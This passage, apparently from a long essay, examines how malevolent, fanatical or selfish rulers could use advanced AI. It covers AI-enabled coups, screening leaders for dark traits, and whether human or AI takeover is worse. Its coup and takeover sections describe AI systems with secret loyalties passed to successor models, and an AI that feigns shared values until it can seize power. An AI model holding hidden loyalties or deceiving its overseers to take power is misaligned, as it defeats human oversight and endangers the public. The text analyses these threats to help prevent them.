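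They also doubt that fanatics want to know more. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and then acquires a superintelligent AI. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If it instead served his wishes, it might spare him that pain and reshape the world to match his beliefs. Such a leader may wish to be more devout rather than wiser or kinder. Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on the risks of advanced AI, similarly expects some people to want an AI that promotes their religion, "not to help me question it or revise it or make it better".

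Ordinary people resist this kind of advice too. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, that person might decide to spend the money on strangers instead, but few people today would follow advice to do so. Politicians likewise choose advisers who share their outlook, and they ask how to act on it but seldom whether it is wrong.

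Better information would probably change some fanatics' minds, especially those of followers who had never heard the other side. It is least likely to persuade a founder or ruler, who has the most to lose by admitting a mistake. So the reply weakens the case against fanatics in general more than the case against fanatical rulers.

### Harm without hatred

A selfish or callous ruler could cause enormous suffering without wanting it. In 2025 the world's factory farms slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals, though hardly anyone who buys cheap meat wants the animals to suffer. The technology that made meat cheaper also made the animals' lives worse. A commenter on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggested that the same could happen with AI. If AI systems can feel pain, and mistreating them turned out to be the easiest way to control them, a selfish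 ruler might do so on a vast scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that people acting from self-interest could create digital servants with poor or even miserable lives.

The reply in that discussion was that selfish people are willing to trade. A ruler who did not value suffering for its own sake might accept a slightly less efficient method that caused less suffering if people who cared about AI welfare gave him something in return. The same offer would not tempt a ruler who wanted the suffering itself.

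Even so, a selfish ruler could do more harm in total. Suppose a selfish ruler used a trillion digital workers and a fanatic tortured a billion enemies. If each worker suffered a thousandth as much as each victim, the two rulers would cause equal suffering. Nobody knows whether digital workers will be able to suffer or how many there will be, so the conclusion that fanatics would do more harm depends on guesses about both, as well as on the rulers' motives.

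A pure conqueror would be ruinous in a different way. In the debate about Genghis Khan, Althaus and his co-authors argued that someone who only wants an empire has no reason to inflict endless suffering and would be open to persuasion and trade. That is plausible once he has won, but until then, a conqueror who wants unlimited territory has the same reason as a fanatic to fight at poor odds. Wars between rulers with advanced technology could kill more people than any past conquest, and a conqueror who was also callous would have no reason to govern the survivors well.

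Broadly benevolent rulers can fail too, though less terribly. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than half the value of the best future humanity could realistically bring about. They argue that this is a narrow target, because the value of a future behaves like the product of many factors. If ten factors each reach 90 per cent of their best level, the product is only 35 per cent, and if one factor reaches only 5 per cent, the product is 5 per cent even when the other nine are perfect.

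"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering and no war. Such a society could still lose most of its potential value through one mistake, such as denying rights to digital beings who deserve them. It might also be far too small, if the best future would fill many galaxies with flourishing lives. Under a sole ruler, nobody could correct an honest mistake of this kind.

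*Better Futures* says less about the worst rulers. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the objection that the factors the model multiplies run only from zero to one, so it leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two terrible features would multiply into a good result. On the narrow-target view, a selfish ruler and a well-meaning but mistaken one might both lose nearly all of the value, but a sadist or fanatic who built a hell would create something worse than an empty universe.

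### Bargaining with someone who owns everything

The argument that selfish rulers do less harm depends heavily on trade. People with different moral views can often make a bargain that benefits them all, which philosophers call moral trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority who want a common-sense utopia and a minority who want as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets almost everything it wants. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

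No shared society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, because the Nazis' aim required a society without Jews. Rival fanatics may also have little to offer each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two groups who worship different gods would gain less from bargaining with each other than with environmentalists, because no single act of worship can serve both gods.

Bargaining can also make things worse, because a ruler can demand payment for not doing harm. Even a ruler who doesn't care about animals either way can threaten to mistreat them if he knows that others care. Paying a sadist to stop is hard to distinguish from paying a ransom, and it would encourage other rulers to use cruelty for gain. On many moral views, suffering counts for more than happiness, so the harm from carrying out a few threats could outweigh the gains from a great deal of honest trade.

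The claim that selfish people are easy to buy off is least useful for a sole ruler, the case where it would matter most. If one person controlled everything, reformers could not buy better treatment for digital workers, because they would own nothing he wanted. A callous ruler would then have no reason to treat the workers better, and a selfish one would have only his weak goodwill.

Forethought's researchers illustrate what is lost when one selfish person owns everything by first imagining a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, so acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies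 of something they value a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off. A selfish person who owned all million galaxies would have nobody to make that agreement with and would fill them with copies of himself.

Sharing power would not guarantee a good result. The researchers note that a widely shared goal could be bad, as with sadism. People who each cared only slightly about punishing evildoers forever could also pool their resources to build a hell that none of them would have built alone.

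## Would control of advanced AI by a few people make catastrophic values more likely?

Every ruler so far has depended on other people. Advanced AI could do much of the work that soldiers, police and officials now do, so whoever controlled it would have far fewer people to persuade, pay or fear.

Many AI safety researchers are trying to build intent-aligned AI, which reliably tries to do what its operator wants. Success would protect people from AI that pursues aims nobody gave it, but not from the operator. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that the worst futures may come from obedient AI in the hands of fanatics.

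Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* gives a sense of how many helpers AI could replace. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads a workforce of that size has to convince its members that the work is worthwhile, or at least acceptable. Governments also have a selfish reason to treat people well, because healthy, contented citizens work harder and pay more tax. Hadshar thinks AI could weaken that reason. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a government could neglect its citizens and lose little, even if it went on holding elections.

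Rulers also lose control when they die. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's many gods with one, but the old religion returned after his death. A ruler with advanced AI could order it to continue his policies after he died, and many copies of the AI could check one another for changes in their goals. AI could also watch the whole population for early signs of resistance. Nobody knows whether an AI's goals would stay the same for centuries, but a ruler's death would no longer reliably end his regime.

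### How a small group could use AI to seize a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained their reasoning in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

He began with how coups work without AI, drawing on the book *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters try to make their victory look certain by capturing a radio station, announcing that the army supports them and occupying a few important buildings. If nobody objects, each officer assumes that the others have accepted the new rulers and does the same. Even a tenth of the army can win this way when most of the rest would have preferred the old government.

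After a coup, the plotters need civilians to cooperate. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which widespread discontent led the military rulers to hand power back. An elected leader who dismantles the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela, also needs many supporters and has to offer them a cause they can believe in. Sufficiently capable AI could replace reluctant soldiers during a coup and reluctant officials afterwards.

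The report's three main risk factors concern who controls the AI and who knows about it. An AI system has a singular loyalty if it obeys one person instead of the law. For example, a government could program military robots to follow every order from the head of state. Davidson thinks this could be enough for a coup without any brilliant strategy, and that it might be legal under current American law.

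AI systems with secret loyalties would appear to work normally while serving a company executive or someone else. If they helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to AI that the army later bought. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. Manufacturers have needed soldiers to use the weapons and have had competitors. A company whose AI controlled most of an army's robots might not need soldiers or have competitors.

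Exclusive access means a small group has much more capable AI than anyone else, which it could use for strategy, persuasion or hacking. Davidson is less sure this would be enough by itself. The group would probably use its advantage to spread AI systems loyal to it.

Copies of one AI system would also behave much more alike than soldiers do. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 38,000. If 100 robots run the same model and all make the same choice, a 10 per cent chance of refusal leaves a 90 per cent chance that they all obey. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar point about companies, which could all suffer the same failure because they use the same AI. It cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of companies'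 use of language models through programming interfaces. Uniformity could also prevent a coup, because if one copy refused, the rest probably would too.

Davidson's preferred safeguard is AI that follows the law and is not loyal to any individual. He also wants at least two companies to train powerful AI separately, so that each company's systems can check the other's for secret loyalties. One company's AI could control a military robot, and another's could shut it down. Outsiders could also monitor how companies and governments use large amounts of computing power.

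AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that a country can be too stable. The United States exists because some British colonies broke the law and left, and AI that always upheld the law might have stopped them. Davidson agreed that the rules must remain open to change. Law-abiding AI would also not restrain a malevolent ruler who had already changed the law.

Some of these plans might fail for practical reasons. Armies inspect what they buy, partly because they fear foreign spies, and Davidson thinks a loyalty hidden in a huge military system may be very hard to keep both secret and working. Coup leaders might also hesitate to trust AI that could be deceiving them. Hadshar points out that most powerful people would lose from one group's takeover and would fight to stop it. A group that took over one government would also still be far from controlling the world.

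### One ruler or a group of ten

A group that seized power with AI could be very small, so it matters how likely such a group is to include a psychopath. A sole ruler picked by lottery would have a 1.2 or 4.5 per cent chance of being one, depending on which of Sanz-García and colleagues' two rates is used. At the lower rate, a group of ten picked the same way would have about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one psychopath (1 − 0.988¹⁰).

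Assuming that power is assigned by lottery is too optimistic if dark traits help people gain it. The last two columns of the table use an assumed correlation of .2 between psychopathy and reaching the top thousandth of the population, which is the upper end of what the evidence from companies supports.

| Chance | Lottery, 1.2% rate | Lottery, 4.5% rate | With selection, 1.2% rate | With selection, 4.5% rate |
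|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sole ruler is a psychopath | 1.2% | 4.5% | 5% | 15% |
| A group of ten includes at least one | 11% | 37% | 42% | 80% |
| At least six of the ten are psychopaths | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 760 |

A group of ten is much more likely than a sole ruler to include a psychopath, but very unlikely to have a majority of them. The risk to everyone else depends on how the group makes decisions. If it votes, the other nine can overrule one psychopath. If decisions must be unanimous, he can block them but not impose his own. If each member can give the AI orders independently, a single psychopath can cause a disaster.

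These figures hold only if members' personalities are unrelated, which is rarely true of people who take power together. A founder chooses colleagues who will put up with him, and decent people may leave a ruthless circle. Suppose that 90 per cent of possible groups draw their members from a pool in which 1 per cent are psychopaths, and the other 10 per cent from a pool in which 36 per cent are. The overall rate is still 4.5 per cent. The chance that a group of ten includes at least one psychopath falls from 37 to 18 per cent, because the psychopaths are clustered in fewer groups. But the chance that most of its members are psychopaths rises from 1 in 670,000 to about 1 in 90.

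Fanaticism clusters even more, because people join a movement for its beliefs. If one person in ten is a fanatic, ten independently chosen leaders have about a 1 in 6,800 chance of a fanatical majority. If all ten come from the same movement, and one movement in ten is fanatical, the chance is about 1 in 10.

One member may also dominate the rest, as Stalin did. Suppose a psychopath takes over half of the groups that include at least one. A group chosen by lottery would then be ruled by a psychopath 6 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 18 per cent at the higher one. That is four or five times the risk from picking a sole ruler by lottery, so a committee protects people only if its members can stop one another from taking over.

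### Is it safer to spread AI widely?

In the table, a sole ruler has an 85 to 95 per cent chance of not being a psychopath, even with selection. A ruler with ordinary feelings might give most of his surplus away. Whoever chose a small group could also screen its members, which is impossible for a whole population. But a ruler who isn't a psychopath may still be a fanatic, and people who seize power don't submit to screening.

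Concentrating power doesn't by itself change how much of it malevolent people hold on average. If 4.5 per cent of people are psychopaths, choosing a single ruler by lottery gives psychopaths all the power 4.5 per cent of the time. Dividing power equally among 1,000 people chosen by lottery almost always gives psychopaths about 4.5 per cent of it. The second arrangement is safer if the other 955 or so people can restrain, outvote or trade with the psychopaths.

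Wide access to advanced AI is more dangerous if one person can use it to do irreparable harm alone, for instance by designing a weapon that nobody can defend against. Keeping such AI from fanatics and malevolent people means restricting access to it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends controls on the computing power needed to build it, along with better security against theft. Such controls would make it harder for a terrorist to get the AI, but they would also leave it with fewer people, who might abuse it themselves.

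Davidson is more worried about the people who already have access to advanced AI. He argues that few people want to kill everyone, and that nearly everybody with power has a reason to stop those who do. But many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI anyway.

Dispersed power can also lead to a race in which rival companies or countries skip safety tests for fear of falling behind. Such a race can itself concentrate power. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the American government fears that China will overtake it and merges the country's AI projects under one council, which two companies gradually come to control. Davidson's example of a coup by a head of state likewise begins with tension between the United States and China and a rush to give AI to the army.

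Davidson thinks a single national project could reduce the risk of a coup compared with 2025, if its designers took great care over checks on its leaders. He expects several regulated projects to be safer still. The disagreement is partly about whether racing or secrecy is the greater danger, since a single project has no domestic rival to race against but also nobody to expose its secrets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe. It argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentration must explain how the influence turns harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. Dark traits and fanaticism explain the harm, and the loss of human helpers is the best available explanation of why correction fails.

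### A human ruler or a rogue AI

Some people who worry about AI might accept concentrated human control to prevent AI from taking over. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson questions whether human rule would be better.

He argues that today's AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans when these helped them survive and reproduce, whereas companies reward AI for being helpful and can monitor its behaviour and, to some extent, its reasoning. AI is also less likely than humans to want revenge or enjoy others' suffering.

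But the comparison is between a human and an AI that have each seized power. An AI that did so would have escaped its makers' control, which suggests that its training had gone badly wrong. People also know much less about what an AI might want than about what humans want, so the worst plausible AI could be worse than the worst plausible human. Davidson, however, thinks seizing power would mainly show that the AI did not accept human correction, and that its other values might still be fairly good.

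Among humans, selection for malevolent traits is stronger than the table suggests, because the table covers people who rise to the top, while a coup leader has also decided to take power that isn't his. Suppose half of all psychopaths would seize power if they had the chance, but only one in 50 other people would. If 1.2 per cent of those with the chance were psychopaths, they would make up 23 per cent of those who seized power. If 4.5 per cent were, they would make up 54 per cent.

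Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his own case. A human ruler with nothing left to fear has less reason to mistreat people. Future AI will probably spend much more of its training on tasks that can be scored automatically, such as programming, and less on learning to be considerate. It could end up caring about productivity for its own sake and fill the future with things that have no value to humans. Davidson still leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

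His argument relies heavily on how AI behaves while companies are watching and rewarding it. An AI that was only pretending to share human values would behave the same way until it had the power to stop. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The commenter added that the title's claim is only that human takeover *might* be worse.

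An AI with strange goals would most likely waste the future, while a sadist or a fanatic might fill it with suffering. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering therefore has more reason to fear a human ruler. But most people value friendship, love and pleasure, so someone who mainly wants a flourishing future has more reason to risk a human ruler.

A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the leader of an AI-enabled coup would have to trust AI to use force and could not easily use people to keep it in check. Davidson expects that if a president mistakenly believed his robot army was loyal, his coup would make it easier for the AI to stage its own. An AI that had imperfectly learned a cruel leader's aims might still be cruel.

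### What companies and governments have done

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic went further in 2026 by writing a similar aim into the document it uses to shape its models' behaviour. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, Anthropic instructs its model Claude in this document to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

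Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to treat its answers as policies by imagining 1,000 people sending the same request. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. If 1.2 per cent of people are psychopaths, about 12 of those 1,000 would be, so this rule helps guard against malevolent users without Claude having to identify them. It protects people less well from a malevolent executive, because whoever controls Claude's training can change the rule.

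The law review article finds a more immediate gap. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and the article concludes that these include the models Anthropic supplies to the American Department of Defense. If so, the refusal is missing in the military, where a coup would most need AI's help. Lawfare published a related criticism of the word "constitution", arguing that a real one protects people by limiting their ruler's power, whereas Anthropic wrote this one mainly for Claude to read.

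Governments have done much more to restrict who may use AI than what its controllers may do with it. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Such powers may keep dangerous AI away from malevolent users, but they don't stop a government from misusing AI.

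Military rules have a similar gap. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. That guards against a malfunctioning weapon, but not against a commander who wants to use it illegally.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) traces six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. In both democracies and autocracies, it found governments using administrative records for law enforcement and political punishment, regulations too weak to deter misuse, and staff who did not follow the rules for human oversight. Formal oversight often did not cover centralised systems controlled by security agencies or armed forces. When many organisations shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible. A leader who wanted to stage a coup would inherit both the data and the lack of supervision.

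### How likely is it?

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, roughly the same as his estimate for an AI takeover, but he called the figure "very made up". He based it on two unlikely steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which multiply to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company or a head of state could stage the coup. He thought the risk was greater in already autocratic countries such as China or Russia, whose rulers have fewer checks left to remove.

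The largest recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers a milder outcome, the spread of authoritarian government among the world's ten largest economies. AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public answered its questions in May and June 2026. Two of the ten economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy, and the typical expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI came to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the typical expert saw about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that three or more would.

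A country can become authoritarian on that index while keeping a large ruling party, rival factions and a human army, so the survey doesn't measure the chance that a handful of people would control everything. It does suggest that experts expect very capable AI to make democracy less secure.

Neither source estimates how likely the person in charge would be to have catastrophic values. Combining Davidson's 10 per cent figure with the illustration in which half of psychopaths would seize power gives a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a psychopath would take over the United States with AI's help. If people who staged coups were no more likely than anyone else to be psychopaths, the chance would be 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

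## Can dangerous traits be detected before someone gains power?

Keeping malevolent people out of power requires someone to recognise them in time, and experienced politicians have failed at this even after meeting a dictator. After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who would keep his word. Six months later Hitler occupied Prague. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill as later saying that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but adding, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". President Truman believed that Stalin would stand by his agreements. Churchill and Truman may have expressed more trust than they felt, since Stalin was their ally.

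Many intellectuals also failed to recognise dangerous leaders. H. G. Wells interviewed Stalin in 1934 and wrote that he had never met anyone more candid, fair and honest. The American journalist Edgar Snow visited Mao's base and portrayed him very favourably in *Red Star over China* (1937). George Bernard Shaw, Jean-Paul Sartre and Martin Heidegger each praised at least one dictator. But most of these writers sympathised with the dictator's cause, so their praise is weak evidence of how well people judge character.

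Some contemporaries saw the danger Hitler posed. In April 1933 Horace Rumbold, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, sent London a long warning about Hitler's aims, based largely on *Mein Kampf*. Chamberlain relied instead on his impression of Hitler in person.

### What a first impression reveals

Strangers can recognise psychopathy from photographs slightly better than chance. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, Olderbak, Bader and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs of men from prisons, nursing and the general community whom interviewers had scored on the PCL:SV, a psychopathy checklist. Americans recruited online rated 30 of the men, and 126 Australian students rated 12. In both groups, the average rater's judgements of psychopathy correlated with the men's scores at .10 to .12. At a correlation of .11, about 53 or 54 of every 100 men who looked more psychopathic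 than average would have checklist scores in the top half, compared with 50 if the raters were guessing.

Accuracy varied widely among the Australian raters, from a correlation of .76 down to −.68, where the ratings were mostly backwards. With only 12 faces to rate, chance alone would produce a spread nearly that wide, so the highest scorers were probably mostly lucky. Students who did better on a reasoning test were somewhat more accurate, but those who were good at reading emotions in faces were not.

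Masui, Yoshizumi and Nakajima (2024), in *Men with high dark triad personality traits can accurately infer dark triad*, found that 170 Japanese participants could recognise dark triad traits in women's faces but not in men's. The faces were composites of several people, which may make any shared features easier to see than in a real face.

Hearing someone talk does not help much either. Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018), in *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, had 108 student judges watch 90-second clips of three strangers, also students, chatting. Judges who could hear the words detected callous, manipulative traits weakly (a standardised coefficient of .10), and judges who saw silent or muffled versions did not detect them. Judges also rated white speakers as more psychopathic than others, although the two groups described themselves similarly.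 Once the researchers allowed for this bias, the judges' accuracy was no longer statistically significant. More trusting judges were worse at recognising the speakers with the highest psychopathy scores, and more empathetic judges were no better than others.

Narcissists benefit from first impressions. In *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?* (2010), Mitja Back and colleagues had 73 new psychology students introduce themselves briefly and then rate one another. The narcissists were more popular, and the entitled, exploitative part of narcissism, which does the most damage in the long run, was the most attractive. Scientific American's *Why Do Narcissists Lose Popularity Over Time?* attributes their appeal to flashy, neat clothes, self-assurance, charming glances and wit, which are much the same things voters see in a candidate.

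### Asking colleagues, or the person concerned

People who know someone well are better judges than strangers. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* had prison case managers rate prisoners using short descriptions of each trait. Their ratings correlated with the prisoners' own answers at .26 for boldness and .30 for disinhibition. Earlier research on roommates found correlations of .52 and .36 for the same traits. The case managers' results were less clear for meanness, the trait that matters most in a ruler.

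Colleagues of an ambitious politician may also be less frank than a roommate. He may have charmed or bribed them, or they may fear that he will find out who criticised him. Althaus and Baumann think peer ratings are harder to manipulate than questionnaires, but don't expect them to solve the problem.

Interviewing a candidate adds little if the interviewer has to spot lies unaided. In the experiment described in *The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits*, 207 people judged whether others were telling the truth and were right 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

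Questionnaires work reasonably well when people have nothing to gain by lying, but people seeking a job or elected office do. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* notes that faking considerably raises scores on desirable traits. In *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, a study of people in the criminal justice system, half of those who scored below the cut-off for psychopathy had answered in a way that made them look unusually virtuous, compared with 12 per cent of those above it. Some of the low scorers were probably hiding psychopathic traits, although high scorers may care less about looking good.

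Some questionnaires include statements to catch liars, such as "I never swear". But a few people really never swear, and *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* reports that scales made of such statements often measure actual personality instead of faking.

### Background checks, hidden tests and brain scans

A background check looks at what someone has done, which is harder to fake than answers to questions. For a top-secret clearance, American investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph. Even so, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. A check also finds only what someone has recorded or is willing to tell investigators, so it is more likely to catch an impulsive person than a careful one.

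Behavioural tests work best when people don't know what is being tested, as in the bug-killing experiment. Some police forces stage situations, such as leaving money where an officer will find it, to see whether the officer steals it. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* describes a game designed to measure dark traits in the workplace. But a presidential candidate playing such a game would know that someone was watching, and could behave well during the game.

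Brain and body measurements may be the hardest to fake. Researchers can record the brain's electrical response to a frightened face, or how much a person's pupils widen at a distressing picture. Althaus and Baumann hope that scans could one day detect pleasure, or a lack of distress, at the sight of suffering. The effects found so far are often small and come from comparing groups, so they are far from enough to identify an individual. Researchers would also have to develop such a test on known psychopaths, who are mostly prisoners.

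### The arithmetic of screening

Even a good test could be wrong about most of the people it flags, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of candidates have dangerous levels of dark traits, and a test flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else. Of 1,000 candidates, it would flag 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 people flagged, or 14 per cent, would be dangerous.

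The test is much more useful for clearing people than for identifying dangerous ones. Of the 886 candidates it clears, 4 are dangerous, so choosing only from this group lowers the risk of picking a dangerous person from 2 per cent to about 0.45 per cent. A party with many good candidates could therefore reasonably pass over everyone the test flagged. Publishing the names would be much harder to defend, because six out of seven people on the list would not be dangerous.

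No method described above performs nearly as well as this hypothetical test. If the trait and the test scores both follow bell curves, and the dangerous people are the top 2 per cent on the trait, the scores would need a correlation of about .75 with the trait to perform this well. The table shows how methods with weaker correlations would perform if they also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of everyone else.

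| Correlation with the trait | Comparable to | Dangerous people flagged | Flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| .11 | Strangers looking at photographs | 15% | 3% |
| .3 | Prison case managers | 29% | 6% |
| .5 | Roommates rating boldness | 49% | 9% |
| .75 | The hypothetical test | 80% | 14% |

The second and third rows are rough, because those correlations are with people's own answers, which may be wrong too.

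Requiring two tests to agree would help if their errors were unrelated. Two tests as good as the hypothetical one would together catch 64 per cent of dangerous candidates and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of others, so 57 per cent of the people they flagged would be dangerous. But if a candidate's charm misled both his colleagues and his interviewer, the second test would add little.

The most capable deceivers are the biggest problem. If the test caught only 20 per cent of them, a pass would lower a candidate's estimated risk from 2 to 1.8 per cent. A pass could also do harm, because voters might trust the candidate more.

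### What Althaus and Baumann propose

Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence and use them to screen people for the most powerful positions, including heads of government and chief executives. They also want these measures to give less weight to impulsiveness than existing ones do.

They argue that a trusted test could help even where people already have suspicions. Many people suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but accusing them was dangerous, and without objective evidence their supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander. If everyone accepted the test, each person would know that the others had seen the result, which would make it easier to act together against the candidate.

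A test would achieve little without a norm against choosing malevolent leaders, even when their ruthlessness might benefit a party or a country. Some voters may want a fairly ruthless leader, and others see malevolence in every opponent but overlook it on their own side. Althaus and Baumann also favour political changes that need no test, such as reducing instability, rewarding cooperation between parties and electing more women, since dark traits are more common among men. They concede that democracy and checks and balances may already be the most promising safeguards. They suggest screening the people whose judgements guide the training of powerful AI.

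Althaus and Baumann's most contested idea is genetic selection. They estimate that genes account for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality. Parents using IVF can already choose between embryos, and might one day avoid those with very high genetic scores for dark traits, for instance the top 1 per cent. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement in general, and think it would be premature to campaign for selection against malevolence. But they argue that if parents start selecting embryos for intelligence, care should be taken to avoid creating highly intelligent sadists.

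With current knowledge, screening embryos for dark traits would have a small effect. A comment on *genetic enhancement as a cause area* cites estimates from about 290,000 people that common genetic variants explain around 10 per cent of the variation in several personality traits. If a genetic score captured all of that 10 per cent for a dark trait, and every parent replaced any embryo in the top 1 per cent of scores, the number of people more than two standard deviations above the mean on the trait would fall by only about 4 per cent.

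### Who would control the test?

Governments could use a test for malevolence against their opponents, as the Soviet Union did with the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". Soviet psychiatrists declared General Pyotr Grigorenko insane after he criticised the government, and confined him in psychiatric hospitals. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness. A brain scan that few people could interpret might be even easier to abuse. Genetic selection could be abused in the same way if a regime treated independence of mind as an "antisocial tendency".

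Another objection is that people should answer for what they have done, not for traits they didn't choose. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers and schools already select people partly on innate traits such as intelligence. That is true, but failing an exam does not mark someone as evil, as failing a test for malevolent traits could. The objection is weaker against background checks and reports from colleagues, because these describe how the person has treated others.

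Screening also can't stop people who take power without anyone's permission, such as revolutionaries and coup leaders. Even where a party can refuse a candidate, it may not want to. Lenin's warning about Stalin reached delegates to the party congress in 1924, and they kept him in his post.

### The case for trying anyway

Jamie Harris is more hopeful, arguing in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (2024) that imperfect screening is probably better than none. The article appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Even a measure as good as the best roommate ratings would cut the risk for a cleared candidate from 2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Harris suggests using the measures on politicians and on staff at AI companies, when they apply, before promotions and during reviews. At first, results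 could be one piece of information among many, with no automatic cut-off. Harris also thinks that few people have worked on the problem, that organisations in the movement could try the tests first, and that companies might make money selling them.

A psychologist who had written a doctorate on the subject disagreed in the comments. He said that personality researchers had studied faking for decades, and that tests that are harder to fake tend to be so much noisier that easily faked ones often predict individual behaviour better. Another commenter replied that an expensive combination of tests could still be worthwhile for a small number of very powerful jobs. The two points are compatible. Screening would be most promising for a few appointed positions, and should rely mainly on reports from former subordinates until better tests exist.

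Some employers already screen for dishonesty. In 1984 Paul Sackett and Michael Harris reported that at least 5,000 companies used "honesty tests". Elected leaders mostly do not go through such checks. In the United States, officials who handle classified information need a security clearance, but the president and members of Congress do not.
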